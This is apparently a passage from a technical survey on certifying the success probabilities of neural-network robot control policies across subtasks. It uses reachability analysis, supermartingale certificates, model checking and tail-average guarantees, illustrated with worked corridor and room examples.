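A search that finds no bad state is good evidence that none exists only if it would probably have found one. Showing this requires the same kind of knowledge as a certificate, such as complete coverage of a finite set or a known L. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on earlier versions of the policy failing in ways similar to the final one. If the final humanoid falls only from poses that earlier versions handled well, the predictor will direct the search away from those poses.

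Searching for bad entry states is still a sensible first step, since a few rollouts may show that a much larger certification test would fail. The designer can then remove the bad states from the entry set or retrain the policy on them.

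## How can proof cover every entry state?

Each rollout begins in a single state, so testing a continuous entry set requires an assumption about the states between those tested. A proof can cover the whole set at once, but it requires a mathematical model of how the system moves. Reachability analysis follows a set of states forward in time. A supermartingale certificate uses a function of the state to bound the probability of failure. If the model is finite, probabilistic model checking can calculate σ exactly.

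### Following a set of states forward

Reachability analysis starts from a set that contains every entry state, such as a box. For each time step, a program calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach from the previous set. If the last set lies inside the exit set and no set on the way touches a wall, the policy succeeds from every entry state.

Suppose a robot enters a corridor up to 1 metre from the centre line. At each step the policy halves this distance, and the uneven floor then pushes the robot sideways by up to 0.1 metres. The largest possible distance falls from 1 metre to 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.3. If the exit set covers everything within 0.3 metres of the centre line, this calculation proves that σ = 1 at every entry state. If the push is at most 0.1 metres with probability 0.999 at each step, independently, the same calculation proves that σ ≥ 0.999³ ≈ 0.997.

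A neural network's output is harder to enclose than a halved distance. *Verisig* (2018) presents a tool that rewrites a network with smooth activation functions as a hybrid system, a set of differential equations that switches between modes. An existing program for hybrid systems can then track sets of states through the network and the physical system together.

### A racing car on any track

Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, used this tool to verify a simulated racing car. The tracks use the same five segment types as in the ROSAC experiments, in an order unknown in advance. Each segment type has a pre-region, which corresponds to the entry set, and a post-region, which corresponds to the exit set. The proof has two conditions:

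1. From every state in a segment's pre-region, the car reaches the post-region without hitting a wall.
2. Every state in a post-region, converted to the next segment's coordinates, lies in that segment's pre-region.

Together these conditions imply that the car completes a track of any length made from the five segment types. The car model is deterministic, so σ = 1 throughout each pre-region and the product along a track is also 1.

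Splitting the task into segments also makes the proof easier. Each computed set of reachable states is slightly too large, and the excess builds up over time until the set touches a wall that the car would never hit. Splitting limits this buildup because each segment's proof starts from a fixed pre-region instead of the enlarged set from the previous segment.

Ivanov and colleagues used an algorithm to choose these regions after training the policies. It simulates the car from starting states sampled from a candidate box. If the car crashes, the algorithm must exclude that starting state. If the car finishes outside the candidate post-region, the algorithm enlarges the post-region to include the finishing point. The resulting boxes agree with all the simulated runs, but only the later proof covers the starting states that were not simulated.

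The car's state has two variables for position, one for heading and one for speed. The policy observes only 21 distances from a laser scanner. For this version, the algorithm found a pre-region 8 centimetres wide and 24 centimetres long on a track 1.5 metres wide. The car's heading could vary by about 0.36 degrees, but its speed could not vary. The verified regions were slightly larger, to allow for the excess in the calculated sets.

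Even for such a small region, each turn required 1,000 proofs. The average time per proof ranged from 5.8 hours for the 90-degree right turn to 12.2 hours for the 120-degree right turn. Together, the four turns took about 36,500 hours of computation, or about 19 days on the 80-core machine if each proof used one core and every core stayed busy.

Most of this time was spent outside the neural networks, which accounted for around half an hour per proof. A laser ray may hit one wall from some states in a set and a different wall from others, so the program has to follow both cases. Some proofs split into more than 70 branches and took over 60 hours. When the policies received the car's exact state instead, covering a pre-region 30 centimetres wide took only 24 proofs per turn, each lasting four to five minutes.

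The straight segments can have any length above a minimum, so no fixed number of steps covers them all. Ivanov and colleagues found a smaller region that the car keeps returning to as it moves along the track. They proved that the car reaches this region from the pre-region, and that whenever it leaves, it comes back farther along without hitting a wall. By induction, the proof covers straight segments of any allowed length.

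### Splitting the entry set into cells

A reachability proof can fail even when the policy works everywhere. In the corridor example, the policy's correction lies between −0.5 and 0.5 for positions from −1 to 1. If the program doesn't track which correction belongs to which position, it subtracts the correction interval from the position interval and gets −1.5 to 1.5. The computed set of positions grows, although the robot always moves towards the centre.

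The remedy is to divide the entry set into cells and do a separate proof for each. For the cell from 0.9 to 1.0, the correction lies between 0.45 and 0.50, so the computed range for the new position is 0.40 to 0.55, while the true range is 0.45 to 0.50. With cells of this width, the program proves that the robot is within 0.55 metres of the centre line before the floor pushes it. The true limit is 0.50 metres, and halving the cell width halves the 0.05-metre excess.

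If every cell has a proof, the uniform guarantee holds for the whole entry set. A computer can work on many cells at once. But halving the cell width in every direction multiplies the number of cells by 2 in one dimension and by 16 in four dimensions.

An early example from the *Verisig* experiments is Mountain Car, in which a neural network drives an underpowered car up a hill. The network's actions differ greatly between starting positions, so the researchers divided the positions into short intervals and verified each one separately. Most intervals took 10 to 15 minutes to verify.

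The computation needed can rise quickly, as it did for the racing car. The car's policy acts every 0.1 seconds, during which the car travels about 24 centimetres, so the switch to the next segment may come late. When Ivanov and colleagues ignored this delay, 20 cells were enough for each turn. Including it added uncertainty along the track and raised the number to 1,000. For the 90-degree right turn, total computation rose from about 44 hours to 5,800.

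Splitting a cell cannot help if it contains a state from which the policy actually fails. Before splitting a cell further, a designer can run the policy from a few states inside it. In a deterministic system, one failed run shows that the designer must retrain the policy or remove that starting state from the entry set.

### A function that bounds the chance of failure

Reachability analysis works best when disturbances have tight limits. For systems with more randomness, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale. This is a continuous function V that assigns a number to every state, with higher numbers closer to danger. For a required success probability p, let λ = 1/(1 − p). The function must satisfy four conditions:

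- V(s) ≥ 0 at every state;
- V(s) ≤ 1 at every entry state;
- V(s) ≥ λ at every unsafe state;
- at every state outside the exit set with V(s) ≤ λ, the expected value of V one step later is at most V(s) − ε, for some fixed ε > 0.

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value. To see why such a function proves a bound on σ, consider a run that starts at any entry state s and stops when the robot reaches the exit set or V reaches λ. Until then, V falls by at least ε per step on average. Since V cannot fall below zero, the expected number of steps before stopping is at most V(s)/ε, so the run stops with probability 1.

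The expected value of V at the stopping time is at most V(s). If the run stops because V has reached λ, the final value is at least λ, so the probability of this outcome cannot exceed V(s)/λ. In all other runs the robot reaches the exit set without entering an unsafe state. Therefore

σ(s) ≥ 1 − V(s)/λ ≥ 1 − 1/λ = p.

The bound holds from every entry state because V is at most 1 at each of them. The argument doesn't use a start distribution, so a rare corner state has to meet the same condition as a common one.

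### A certificate for a slippery corridor

Suppose a corridor has positions 0 to 6, with the exit at 0 and lava at 6. At each step, the robot moves one position towards the exit with probability 0.8 and slips one position back with probability 0.2. The entry set contains positions 1 and 2. Take

V(i) = 3^(i−2).

From any position between 1 and 5, the expected next value is (0.8/3 + 0.2 × 3) V(i) ≈ 0.867 V(i). V therefore falls by about 13 percent per step on average, and the smallest expected decrease is 0.044, at position 1. Both entry states have V ≤ 1, and the lava has V = 81, so λ = 81.

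| Starting position | V | Proved lower bound on success | Exact success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.996 | 0.9993 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.988 | 0.996 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.963 | 0.985 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.889 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 27 | 0.667 | 0.750 |

The function proves a uniform guarantee of 0.988 for the entry set, where σ_min is 0.996. It also gives a separate lower bound for every other position. If the required probability were 0.95, the designer could add position 3 to the entry set without a new proof, but not position 4.

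These bounds allow the robot unlimited time, but a subtask has a time limit T. Within 10 steps, the success probability from position 2 is 0.981, which is below the bound of 0.988. The designer must therefore subtract from the bound the probability that the run is still in progress after T steps. V is multiplied by 0.867 per step on average and is at least 1/3 before the exit, so this probability is at most 3 × 0.867^T. With T = 50 it is at most about 0.002, and the bound becomes 0.985.

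### Learning and checking a certificate

For a neural-network policy in a continuous space, a suitable V is hard to find by hand, so Žikelić and colleagues train a second neural network to represent it. A learner adjusts V, and usually the policy too, to satisfy the four conditions at sampled states. A verifier then checks the conditions over the whole state space. If it finds states that violate a condition, the learner trains on them and the verifier checks again.

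The verifier covers the state space with a grid in which every state is within distance τ of a grid point. At each relevant grid point it checks a stricter form of the fourth condition: the expected next value of V must be below V(s) − τK. Here

K = L_V (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1),

where L_V, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of V, the dynamics and the policy. The margin τK covers all the states between grid points.

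Sampling-based covers of the entry set need a Lipschitz constant for σ, which is unknown. The certificate avoids this problem by using constants for V and the policy, and a program can calculate upper bounds on both from the networks' weights. The designer still has to supply L_f and the exact distribution of the noise. To bound the expected value of V at the next state, the verifier divides the range of the noise into intervals, finds an upper bound on V for each, and weights it by the interval's probability.

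In three tests, the method verified success probabilities of up to 93.3 percent for a linear system with two state variables, 92.1 percent for a pendulum, and 90.4 percent for a task with two obstacles. Each search had a time limit of three hours. An earlier kind of certificate, which considers the exit first and then safety, reached 83.4 percent for the linear system and 47.9 percent for the pendulum, and gave no result for the task with obstacles.

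Žikelić and colleagues also started from policies with very little training. When they kept these policies fixed, the search found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When the learner could also change the policy, the method verified 96.7 percent for the linear system and 80.9 percent for the obstacle task, but still failed for the pendulum. The loop can repair a policy if it is good enough to begin with. A failed search does not prove that σ is low, since the learner may have missed a valid V.

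### Multiplying certified bounds along a graph

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to long tasks. Its algorithm, CLAPS, starts from the same kind of graph as DIRL. It learns a policy and a certificate for every edge it needs, and uses binary search to find the highest probability it can certify.

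CLAPS processes the vertices in an order that places each one after all its predecessors. If B(v) is the certified probability of reaching region v from the start, then

B(v) = max over edges from u to v of B(u) × p(u, v),

where p(u, v) is the certified bound for the edge. CLAPS skips edges that leave a region whose B is already below the requirement for the whole task, because no route through that region could meet it.

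A certified bound holds from every state in the region, so unlike the success rates in DIRL, it does not depend on the path the robot took to get there. CLAPS can therefore multiply the bounds along any path and choose the path with the largest product, without estimating the distribution of states in which the robot arrives.

The 2023 paper also proves a tighter bound from the same certificate. If V shrinks by a factor γ per step on average and the system needs at least N steps to reach an unsafe state, then

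σ(s) ≥ 1 − γ^N / λ

at every entry state. In the slippery corridor, the lava is at least four steps from either entry position, so the guarantee rises from 0.988 to 0.993. For typical values in the paper's experiments, certifying 99.9 percent takes a λ of about 100 instead of 1,000.

Žikelić and colleagues tested CLAPS in a nine-room building, where the state is the agent's position and random noise disturbs every step. The agent starts in a small square in one corner room and must reach a similar square in the opposite corner without touching a wall. A single policy for the whole task occasionally hit a wall, and the 2022 method could not certify any success probability for it.

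CLAPS had up to four hours per subtask and certified nine of them, with bounds from 57.7 to 75.1 percent. The best route used three subtasks with bounds of 72.3, 61.5 and 74.5 percent, whose product is about 33 percent. CLAPS could not certify a subtask on a simpler route through another corner room.

This guarantee is valid from every starting state, whereas the undivided task had no guarantee. But to meet a safety requirement of 95 percent, each of the three subtasks would need a bound of about 98.3 percent. The bounds also appear loose, since none of the plotted runs of the three policies touched a wall. A planner that relied on these bounds would reject a route that may work almost every time.

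### Certificates for higher probabilities

High probabilities are hard to prove because λ grows without limit as p approaches 1. V has to rise from at most 1 in the entry set to at least λ in the unsafe set. Its Lipschitz constant must therefore be at least (λ − 1) divided by the distance between the two sets, and a large Lipschitz constant requires a very fine grid.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to represent the logarithm of V instead. The function then only has to rise from 0 to ln λ. If the distance between the sets is 1, the smallest possible Lipschitz constants are:

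| Required success probability | Ordinary certificate | Logarithmic certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.6 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 9.2 |
| 0.999999 | 999,999 | 13.8 |

In the slippery corridor, for example, the logarithm of V is a straight line that rises by 1.1 per position. The fourth condition becomes

ln E[exp(W(next state))] ≤ W(s) − ε,

where W is the logarithmic certificate. If W satisfies the new conditions, exp(W) satisfies the old ones, so the proof that covers every entry state still applies.

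Checking the new condition directly also lets the verifier use a coarser grid. In one example with a required probability of 0.9999, Badings and colleagues calculate that the grid can be more than 60 times coarser in each direction, which means at least 3,600 times fewer points in two dimensions and about 13 million times fewer in four. They also calculate tighter Lipschitz constants for neural networks by giving different neurons different weights. For a small network in the paper, this weighting and a second refinement reduce the Lipschitz bound from 10 to 4.

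The verifier splits cells only where the proof fails. If a condition fails at a cell's grid point, the candidate certificate is wrong, and the learner has to change it. If the condition holds there, but not by the margin needed to cover the rest of the cell, the verifier divides that cell and checks only the new, smaller ones. The size of the shortfall determines how finely it divides the cell.

With these changes, Badings and colleagues verified success probabilities as high as 99.9999 percent. Five subtasks with that bound would guarantee 99.9995 percent for the whole task. With a bound of 96.7 percent, the highest that the 2022 method verified in its tests, five subtasks would guarantee about 85 percent. Adding state variables still makes verification harder, because the grid has to cover the whole state space, not just the entry set. With 100 points per variable, the grid has 10,000 points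 for two variables and 100 million for four.

Later work has extended certificates to more kinds of motion. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) presents the first neural certificates for systems that change continuously in time. They can also guarantee that the system stays in the target set after reaching it. *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2026) addresses random changes of state on contact, such as when a ball bounces unpredictably off a wall. Earlier certificates did not cover these changes.

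Finding a policy that can be certified is still hard. According to *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), deep policies often fail certification, and designers then retrain them with little guidance on what to improve.

### Exact values on a finite model

If the model has finitely many states, a program can calculate σ exactly. Let σ_t(s) be the probability of reaching the exit set within t steps from state s. It is 1 in the exit set and 0 in unsafe states. For every other state, σ_0(s) = 0 and

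σ_{t+1}(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π) σ_t(s′),

where P(s′ | s, π) is the probability that the robot moves to s′ when it follows the policy. After T rounds, the program has σ(s) for every entry state, and the smallest of these values is σ_min. Probabilistic model checkers automate calculations of this kind. In the slippery corridor, ten rounds give σ(1) = 0.993 and σ(2) = 0.981.

The grid labyrinth of Neary and colleagues has 1,600 states, and each action has at most three outcomes. With a time limit of 100 steps, the calculation would take fewer than half a million multiplications, or well under a second on an ordinary computer. A designer who knew the slip probability could therefore replace the 300 pooled rollouts with the exact σ_min for each subtask. If the policy has no memory, the neural network adds little difficulty because the program evaluates it only once per state.

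*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses a finite grid for a racing car on a track divided into segments, each with its own goal region. It also studies TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. TaxiNet makes markedly different errors in bright and dark conditions, so the analysis treats the two conditions as separate scenarios. A success probability calculated from error rates in bright light does not apply in the dark.

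A continuous system first needs a finite approximation. Žikelić and colleagues point out that the approximation error accumulates at every step, so the finite model has to grow with the length of the task. If the transition probabilities are wrong by at most δ in total variation distance, σ is wrong by at most Tδ after T steps. Guaranteeing an error in σ of at most 0.01 over 100 steps therefore requires δ ≤ 0.0001. Short subtasks help, although their errors still add up along a route. Delgrange and colleagues' learned room models are also finite approximations, but their measured errors are averages and do not bound δ at every state.

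### Errors in the model

All these proofs are about the model, so they may not hold for the real system if the model is wrong. The racing car's proof assumes exact equations of motion, a fixed speed at the start of each segment and perfect laser measurements. On a real track, a heading error of half a degree at a handover would put the car outside the pre-region that the algorithm found, so the proof would no longer cover the next segment.

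A certificate with some slack can tolerate a moderate error in the model. In the slippery corridor, where the assumed slip probability is 20 percent, V(i) = 3^(i−2) decreases on average for any slip probability below 25 percent. If the true slip probability is 24 percent, the success probability from position 2 is 0.991. The 0.996 calculated from the assumed model is then too high, but the certificate's lower bound of 0.988 still holds. A designer who is unsure of the slip probability can look for a certificate that satisfies the conditions for every plausible value.

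A larger change may affect only part of the environment. *VeRecycle* (2025) studies how to recover guarantees from an existing certificate after the system changes. One way is to treat the changed region as unsafe and replace λ with the lowest value of V inside it. This works because the expected-decrease condition concerns a single step at a time, so it still holds outside the region. If the floor changes at position 5 of the corridor, where V = 27, the guarantee for the entry set falls from 0.988 to 1 − 1/27 ≈ 0.963. A change at position 4 lowers it to 0.889, and a change at position 2, inside the entry set, leaves no guarantee.

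## Which guarantees lie between the average and the worst case?

A uniform guarantee can be no higher than the policy's success probability from its worst entry state, however rarely the robot arrives there. In the room with 100 entry states, five corner states limit the guarantee to 0.20. If the policy always failed from one state that the robot reached once in a million arrivals, the guarantee would be 0, and the high-level model would rule out every route through the room. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, find a similar fault in planning with sets of states, which in effect treats all possible outcomes of a skill as equally likely.

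A robot that rarely reaches a bad state under one plan may reach it on every run under a new plan, or after the policy for the previous room is retrained. A guarantee that ignores rare states therefore has to limit where the robot may arrive, and another subtask has to keep the robot within that limit.

### A good subset of the entry set

One way to set the limit is to divide the entry set into a good subset G and the rest. Let g be a lower bound on σ inside G, and let b be a lower bound outside it, which is 0 if the designer knows nothing about those states. If at most a share r of arrivals fall outside G, the success rate in the running system is at least

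(1 − r) g + r b.

In the room with 100 entry states, G contains the 95 good states, so g = 0.99 and b = 0.20. The bound is 0.99 − 0.79r, which meets the 0.95 requirement if r is at most 0.0506. Without any bound for the corners, r would have to be at most 0.0404. The formula includes neither the start distribution D nor how arrivals spread within each part.

By the chain identity, the bounds for successive rooms multiply. Three such rooms with r = 0.05 give a bound of 0.9505³ = 0.859. The high-level model predicted the same number from test averages, but here it is a lower bound.

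The limit r must come from the previous subtask. A limit measured on one route applies only to that route. For the limit to hold on other routes too, the previous policy must land in G with probability at least q from every state in its own good subset. This is a uniform guarantee with smaller entry and exit sets, so Theorem 1 applies to the q values.

The theorem counts every landing outside G as a failure. Suppose the previous policy crosses its room with probability 0.97, and 5 percent of its crossings end in a corner. Then q is 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.9215, and the theorem gives 0.912 for both rooms. The true rate is 0.922, because some runs that land in a corner still succeed. A fallback policy for those runs could raise that rate further.

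A scenario bound does not identify G, because it limits how much of D is bad without showing where the bad states are.

### Funnels and skill preconditions

Robot designers were excluding states from which a controller might fail long before they used learned policies. Burridge and colleagues designed a ball-batting system in which each controller's goal lay inside the next controller's domain, the region from which the next controller succeeds. The true domains had complicated shapes, so they replaced each with a smaller ellipsoid in the space of the ball's horizontal positions and velocities. They adjusted the main ellipsoid by hand until a simulated bounce mapped it into itself. The final system used 11 controllers and 14 ellipsoids.

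In theory r was zero, but noise sometimes carried the ball out of every ellipsoid. The simulator's regions for batting the ball over the obstacle were too small for the real robot, so Burridge and colleagues had to redraw them from recorded bounces. The robot had some protection against such errors because, instead of following a fixed sequence, it used the highest-priority controller whose domain contained the ball.

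Konidaris and colleagues based a theory of planning on the same inclusion test. A skill's precondition is the set of states in which it can run. The planner starts with a set of possible states, calculates the set that the first skill could lead to, and checks that this set lies inside the next skill's precondition. They prove (Theorem 1) that a plan is certain to be executable exactly when every check succeeds. A standard planner found plans of up to 13 steps in about three milliseconds, using hand-built sets for a simulated playroom with 33 state variables.

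A planner that uses learned sets can reject a plan that works. To press a button in the playroom, the agent's hand must be within 0.05 units of it in each direction, and the skill that moves the hand there leaves it within exactly that range. If the learned range of final positions is even slightly too wide, the inclusion test fails and the planner rejects the plan. Konidaris and colleagues therefore replaced the sets with probability distributions for realistic robot problems.

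### Shrinking a starting region automatically

AutoSpec, a framework by Ambadkar and colleagues, can use failed runs to find a good subset. It first tries changing the target region or the unsafe region, then adding a waypoint. If neither helps, its PastRefine procedure looks for a hyperplane, a flat boundary, that separates the starting states of successful runs from those of failed ones. The successful side becomes a new region and replaces the old one as the start of that edge. The old region stays in the graph for other edges.

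PastRefine shrinks the starting region for one edge. The failing side of the region loses its edge to the target, so the two sides do not get separate success probabilities. The refinement procedure of Neary and colleagues keeps the entry sets fixed and instead changes the required probabilities p_c.

In a nine-room building where the goal was unreachable from part of the starting region, PastRefine raised the success rate from 40 to 80 percent. In a 100-room building, PastRefine and two other refinements together raised DIRL's success rate from almost 0 to about 60 percent. In randomly generated 100-room buildings, the rate rose from about 20 percent to between 50 and 60 percent, and computing time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds. AutoSpec failed with LSTS, which spreads its training over all edges at once. Several edges never produced a successful run, so AutoSpec had no good starting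 states to learn from.

These figures are averages. Ambadkar and colleagues ran each edge's policy 1,000 times and multiplied the success rates along the best path. Removing entry states from which the policy often fails raises such an average even if the policy stays the same. In the room with 100 entry states, removing the corners raises it from 0.9505 to 0.99. This makes the previous edge harder, because its target region shrinks. If the whole task begins in that region, there is no previous edge, and the refined task is easier.

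Ambadkar and colleagues also prove that every run that satisfies the refined specification satisfies the original one. This theorem is about individual runs, so it gives no lower bound on σ in the new region. A state with low σ may remain there because one sampled run happened to succeed, or because a flat boundary cannot exclude it.

### Several entry regions with separate probabilities

A designer can also make the corners a separate high-level state instead of excluding them. The model then has two success probabilities for the room, 0.99 from the open part and 0.20 from the corners. Each is a uniform guarantee within its part.

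The previous subtask must now specify how often the robot lands in each part. Suppose that, from every entry state, it succeeds with probability at least p and lands in the open part with probability at least q. Both subtasks together then succeed with probability at least

0.99 q + 0.20 (p − q).

Lower bounds on p and q are enough because the robot is more likely to succeed from the open part than from a corner. If p is 0.95 and 30 percent of successful runs end in a corner, q is 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665 and the bound is 0.715. A model that uses only σ_min would give a bound of 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19.

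For a longer route, the planner works backwards, using the bound for each part of a room as the value of landing in that part. If 30 percent of the robot's arrivals at each of three rooms are in a corner, whichever part it came from, this calculation gives 0.427, the true success rate. A room needs four numbers if it has two entry parts and its exits lead to two parts of the next room. With k parts on each side, it needs k² numbers.

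Splitting one entry set may force the designer to split others. Suppose the previous policy always lands in the open part when it starts on the left and in a corner when it starts on the right. Then the best value of q that holds from every entry state is 0. To get a useful bound, the designer must also split the previous room's entry set into left and right, and perhaps do the same in the room before that.

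Konidaris and colleagues give the example of a skill for walking through whichever door the robot is facing. Where the robot ends up depends on where it starts, but a separate version of the skill for each door removes most of this dependence. In general, they look for a division C of the starting states such that

P(s′ | o, s) = P(s′ | o, C(s)),

where o is the skill and s′ is the state in which it ends. Once the planner knows the part C(s), the exact starting state provides no further information about the outcome. A lower bound requires less, because σ may vary within a part as long as it stays above the bound.

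The test used a video game with ladders, doors and a key. A program used data from 4,000 skill executions to divide nine skills into 39 versions by grouping similar starting states and outcomes. One version of the "jump left" skill reaches a ledge about half the time and otherwise lands on the floor below. A version can therefore be useful to a planner even if its success is uncertain.

If the policies are not yet fixed, there may also be a trade-off between p and q. A slower policy might avoid the corners but run out of time more often, so planning requires knowing which combinations of p and q are achievable. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (2024) studies MDPs with several entrances and exits, joined end to end, and bounds the best achievable combinations from below and above.

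### The mean over the worst starts

A designer who cannot describe the bad states in advance can bound the tail average T(α), the mean of σ over the worst fraction α of the start distribution D. The calculation takes entry states from the lowest σ upwards until their total probability under D reaches α, counting only part of the last state if necessary, and averages σ over that portion. T(1) is the ordinary average. If the entry set is finite and every state has positive probability under D, T(α) equals σ_min once α is small enough.

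In finance, this quantity is the conditional value at risk. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies it to an agent's total reward and notes that it equals the lowest mean under any reweighting that increases no outcome's probability by more than a factor of 1/α. For entry states, the corresponding statement is that if the coverage factor C is at most 1/α, then

m(ν) ≥ T(α),

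where m(ν) is the success rate under the arrival distribution ν.

To prove it, let t be the value of σ at which the list stops, and let τ be the distribution D restricted to the worst fraction α and rescaled to add up to 1. Then τ(s) = D(s)/α where σ(s) < t, and τ(s) = 0 where σ(s) > t. Since ν and τ both add up to 1, subtracting t from every σ(s) does not change the difference between the two means:

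m(ν) − T(α) = Σ [ν(s) − τ(s)] [σ(s) − t].

No term in this sum is negative:

- Where σ(s) < t, the coverage condition gives ν(s) ≤ D(s)/α = τ(s), so neither factor is positive.
- Where σ(s) > t, τ(s) is 0, so neither factor is negative.
- Where σ(s) = t, the term is 0.

The bound cannot be improved without more information about ν, because τ itself is an arrival distribution that satisfies the condition.

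For C = 6 in the room with 100 entry states, α is 1/6. The worst sixth of D consists of the corners, with probability 0.05, and good states with probability 0.1167. The tail average is

6 × (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.1167 × 0.99) = 0.753.

The coverage bound is 0.703 because it allows every state to become six times as likely at once, which would make the probabilities add up to 6. The tail average requires any extra probability on the corners to come from other states. It is never below the coverage bound, and it equals the true success rate when 30 percent of arrivals are spread evenly over the corners. Tail averages can also be multiplied along a route, with α = 1/C for each subtask. For three such rooms, the product is 0.427, compared with 0.347 from the coverage bound.

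*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses tail averages to test prediction models on groups of people. It looks for the worst average performance in any group that makes up at least a share α of the data. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) shows that this minimum group size is equivalent to a limit of 1/α on the probability ratio ν(s)/D(s), where ν is the group's distribution and D is the distribution of all the data. If ν(s) ≤ D(s)/α everywhere, then (D − αν)/(1 − α) is a valid distribution for the remaining data, so D is a mixture in which ν has weight α.

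Li and colleagues also reverse the calculation to find the smallest α for which performance is acceptable. In the room with 100 entry states, this α is 0.9875 for a required success rate of 0.95, so C can be at most about 1.013. For a required rate of 0.75, α is about 0.165 and C can be as high as 6.1. A designer could publish the whole curve T(α) with the subtask so that anyone reusing it could look up the value for their own C.

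### Measuring a tail average

The order of averaging matters when a tester estimates T(α). *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) distinguishes three versions of the conditional value at risk, which give different results for the room when α is 1/6:

| How the tester takes the tail | Result |
|---|---|
| Calculate σ at each state, then average over the worst sixth of states | 0.753 |
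| Average over the worst sixth of all single rollouts | 0.703 |
| Take the worst sixth of rollouts at each state, then average over all states | 0.893 |

The tail over single rollouts contains all the failures, so it reproduces the coverage bound, which is safe but too low. The last version is unsafe because results from the good states offset those from the corners. Its value of 0.893 is far above the 0.753 success rate that C = 6 allows.

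A tester could estimate σ by adapting the method of Li and colleagues. They use part of the data to fit a model that predicts average performance from chosen attributes, which for entry states might be the robot's position and speed. They then apply the tail calculation to the rest of the data and correct for the main effect of errors in the fitted model. The estimated tail average may still be too high if the model blends performance in the corners with performance nearby. In a small finite entry set, repeated rollouts from each state avoid this problem.

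### Distributions at both ends of a subtask

The guarantees for a good subset G and for a tail average over the worst starts both have the form "success is at least p for every arrival distribution in a family 𝒫". For the good subset, 𝒫 contains the distributions that put at most a share r of their probability outside G. For the tail average, it contains those with coverage factor at most 1/α. For the uniform guarantee, 𝒫 contains every distribution on the entry set, and for the average-case guarantee it contains only D.

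A complete contract must also specify a family of distributions at the exit. If subtask i starts from any distribution in 𝒫_i, the end states of its successful runs must follow a distribution in 𝒫_{i+1}. By induction, every subtask on the route starts from a distribution that its contract covers, so the route succeeds with probability at least the product of the guaranteed success rates.

A contract can require success for every value of some parts of the state and average over the others. Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, allow each input to a component to be either probabilistic or nondeterministic, with no assumed probabilities. They show that such contracts still compose. The designer of a warehouse robot could require success from every position in the doorway but average over the positions of the forklifts.

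Konidaris and colleagues' probabilistic planner calculates the distribution of states the robot may be in after each skill, and multiplies the probabilities that each next skill can run. The product has the same form as the chain identity, but its factors are the probabilities that a skill can start, not that it succeeds.

This calculation is simplest if a skill ends in the same distribution of states wherever it starts, because each skill then needs only one exit distribution. Konidaris and colleagues also identify a weaker sufficient condition, in which the final distribution may depend on the starting state but the probability of being able to run each possible next skill may not. Delgrange and colleagues assume the stronger condition when they give each door a fixed entrance distribution.

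Real policies only approximate this independence, so a contract has to tolerate some mismatch. Let d_i be the total variation distance between the actual arrivals at subtask i and its declared start distribution D_i. Running the same policy from two start distributions cannot increase the distance between the resulting distributions, as long as failures count as one of the outcomes. Looking only at successful runs can increase it, but at most by a factor of 1/m_i, where m_i is the success rate under D_i. If successful runs from D_i end within δ_i of D_{i+1}, then

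d_{i+1} ≤ d_i / m_i + δ_i.

In a task made of three copies of the room with 100 entry states, the robot starts the first room with equal weight on each entry state, and each δ_i is 0.01. The mismatch is 0 at the first room, 0.01 at the second and about 0.021 at the third. The largest and smallest values of σ differ by 0.79, so the success rates are at least 0.9505, 0.943 and 0.934. The product of these bounds is 0.837, close to the predicted 0.859.

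δ is hard to check. Even if arrivals followed the declared distribution exactly, a sample of 300 arrivals spread over 100 states would appear to be about 0.22 away from it. Reducing this apparent distance to 0.01 would take about 160,000 arrivals. Checking only the share of arrivals in the corners takes far fewer. If the true share is 5 percent, 300 arrivals give a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

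### Retraining and reuse

Suppose an engineer retrains the policy for the previous room, and the share of arrivals in the corners rises from 5 to 30 percent. These arrivals are either spread evenly over the five corner states or all in one of them, and the true success rate is 0.753 in both cases. The table shows what a designer can guarantee for the room in each case if the neighboring subtasks supply exact limits.

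| Guarantee | What the designer needs from the neighbors | Corner arrivals spread evenly | All corner arrivals in one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Arrival in the entry set | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Good subset | A limit on the share of arrivals outside it | 0.753 | 0.753 |
| Split entry set | The probability of landing in each part | 0.753 | 0.753 |
| Tail average | A limit on the coverage factor | 0.753 | 0.20 |
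| Distance from D | A limit on the total variation distance | 0.753 | 0.721 |
| Average under D | Arrivals distributed as D | No valid bound | No valid bound |

The tail average drops to 0.20 because the coverage factor rises to 30, and the corner states, at five percent of D, are enough to fill the worst thirtieth. The good subset and the split entry set do better because they use the location of the bad states. They don't depend on how the robot's arrivals are distributed among the corners.

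The intermediate guarantees also differ in what happens when the plan changes. With a split entry set, the room's two success probabilities stay valid on any route, as a uniform guarantee does, but the planner needs new landing probabilities if the robot comes from a different room. A guarantee that fixes r, C or d in advance holds for any plan within that limit. If a plan exceeds the limit, the designer can still calculate a lower value from the old test results if they include σ for each part or the whole curve T(α).

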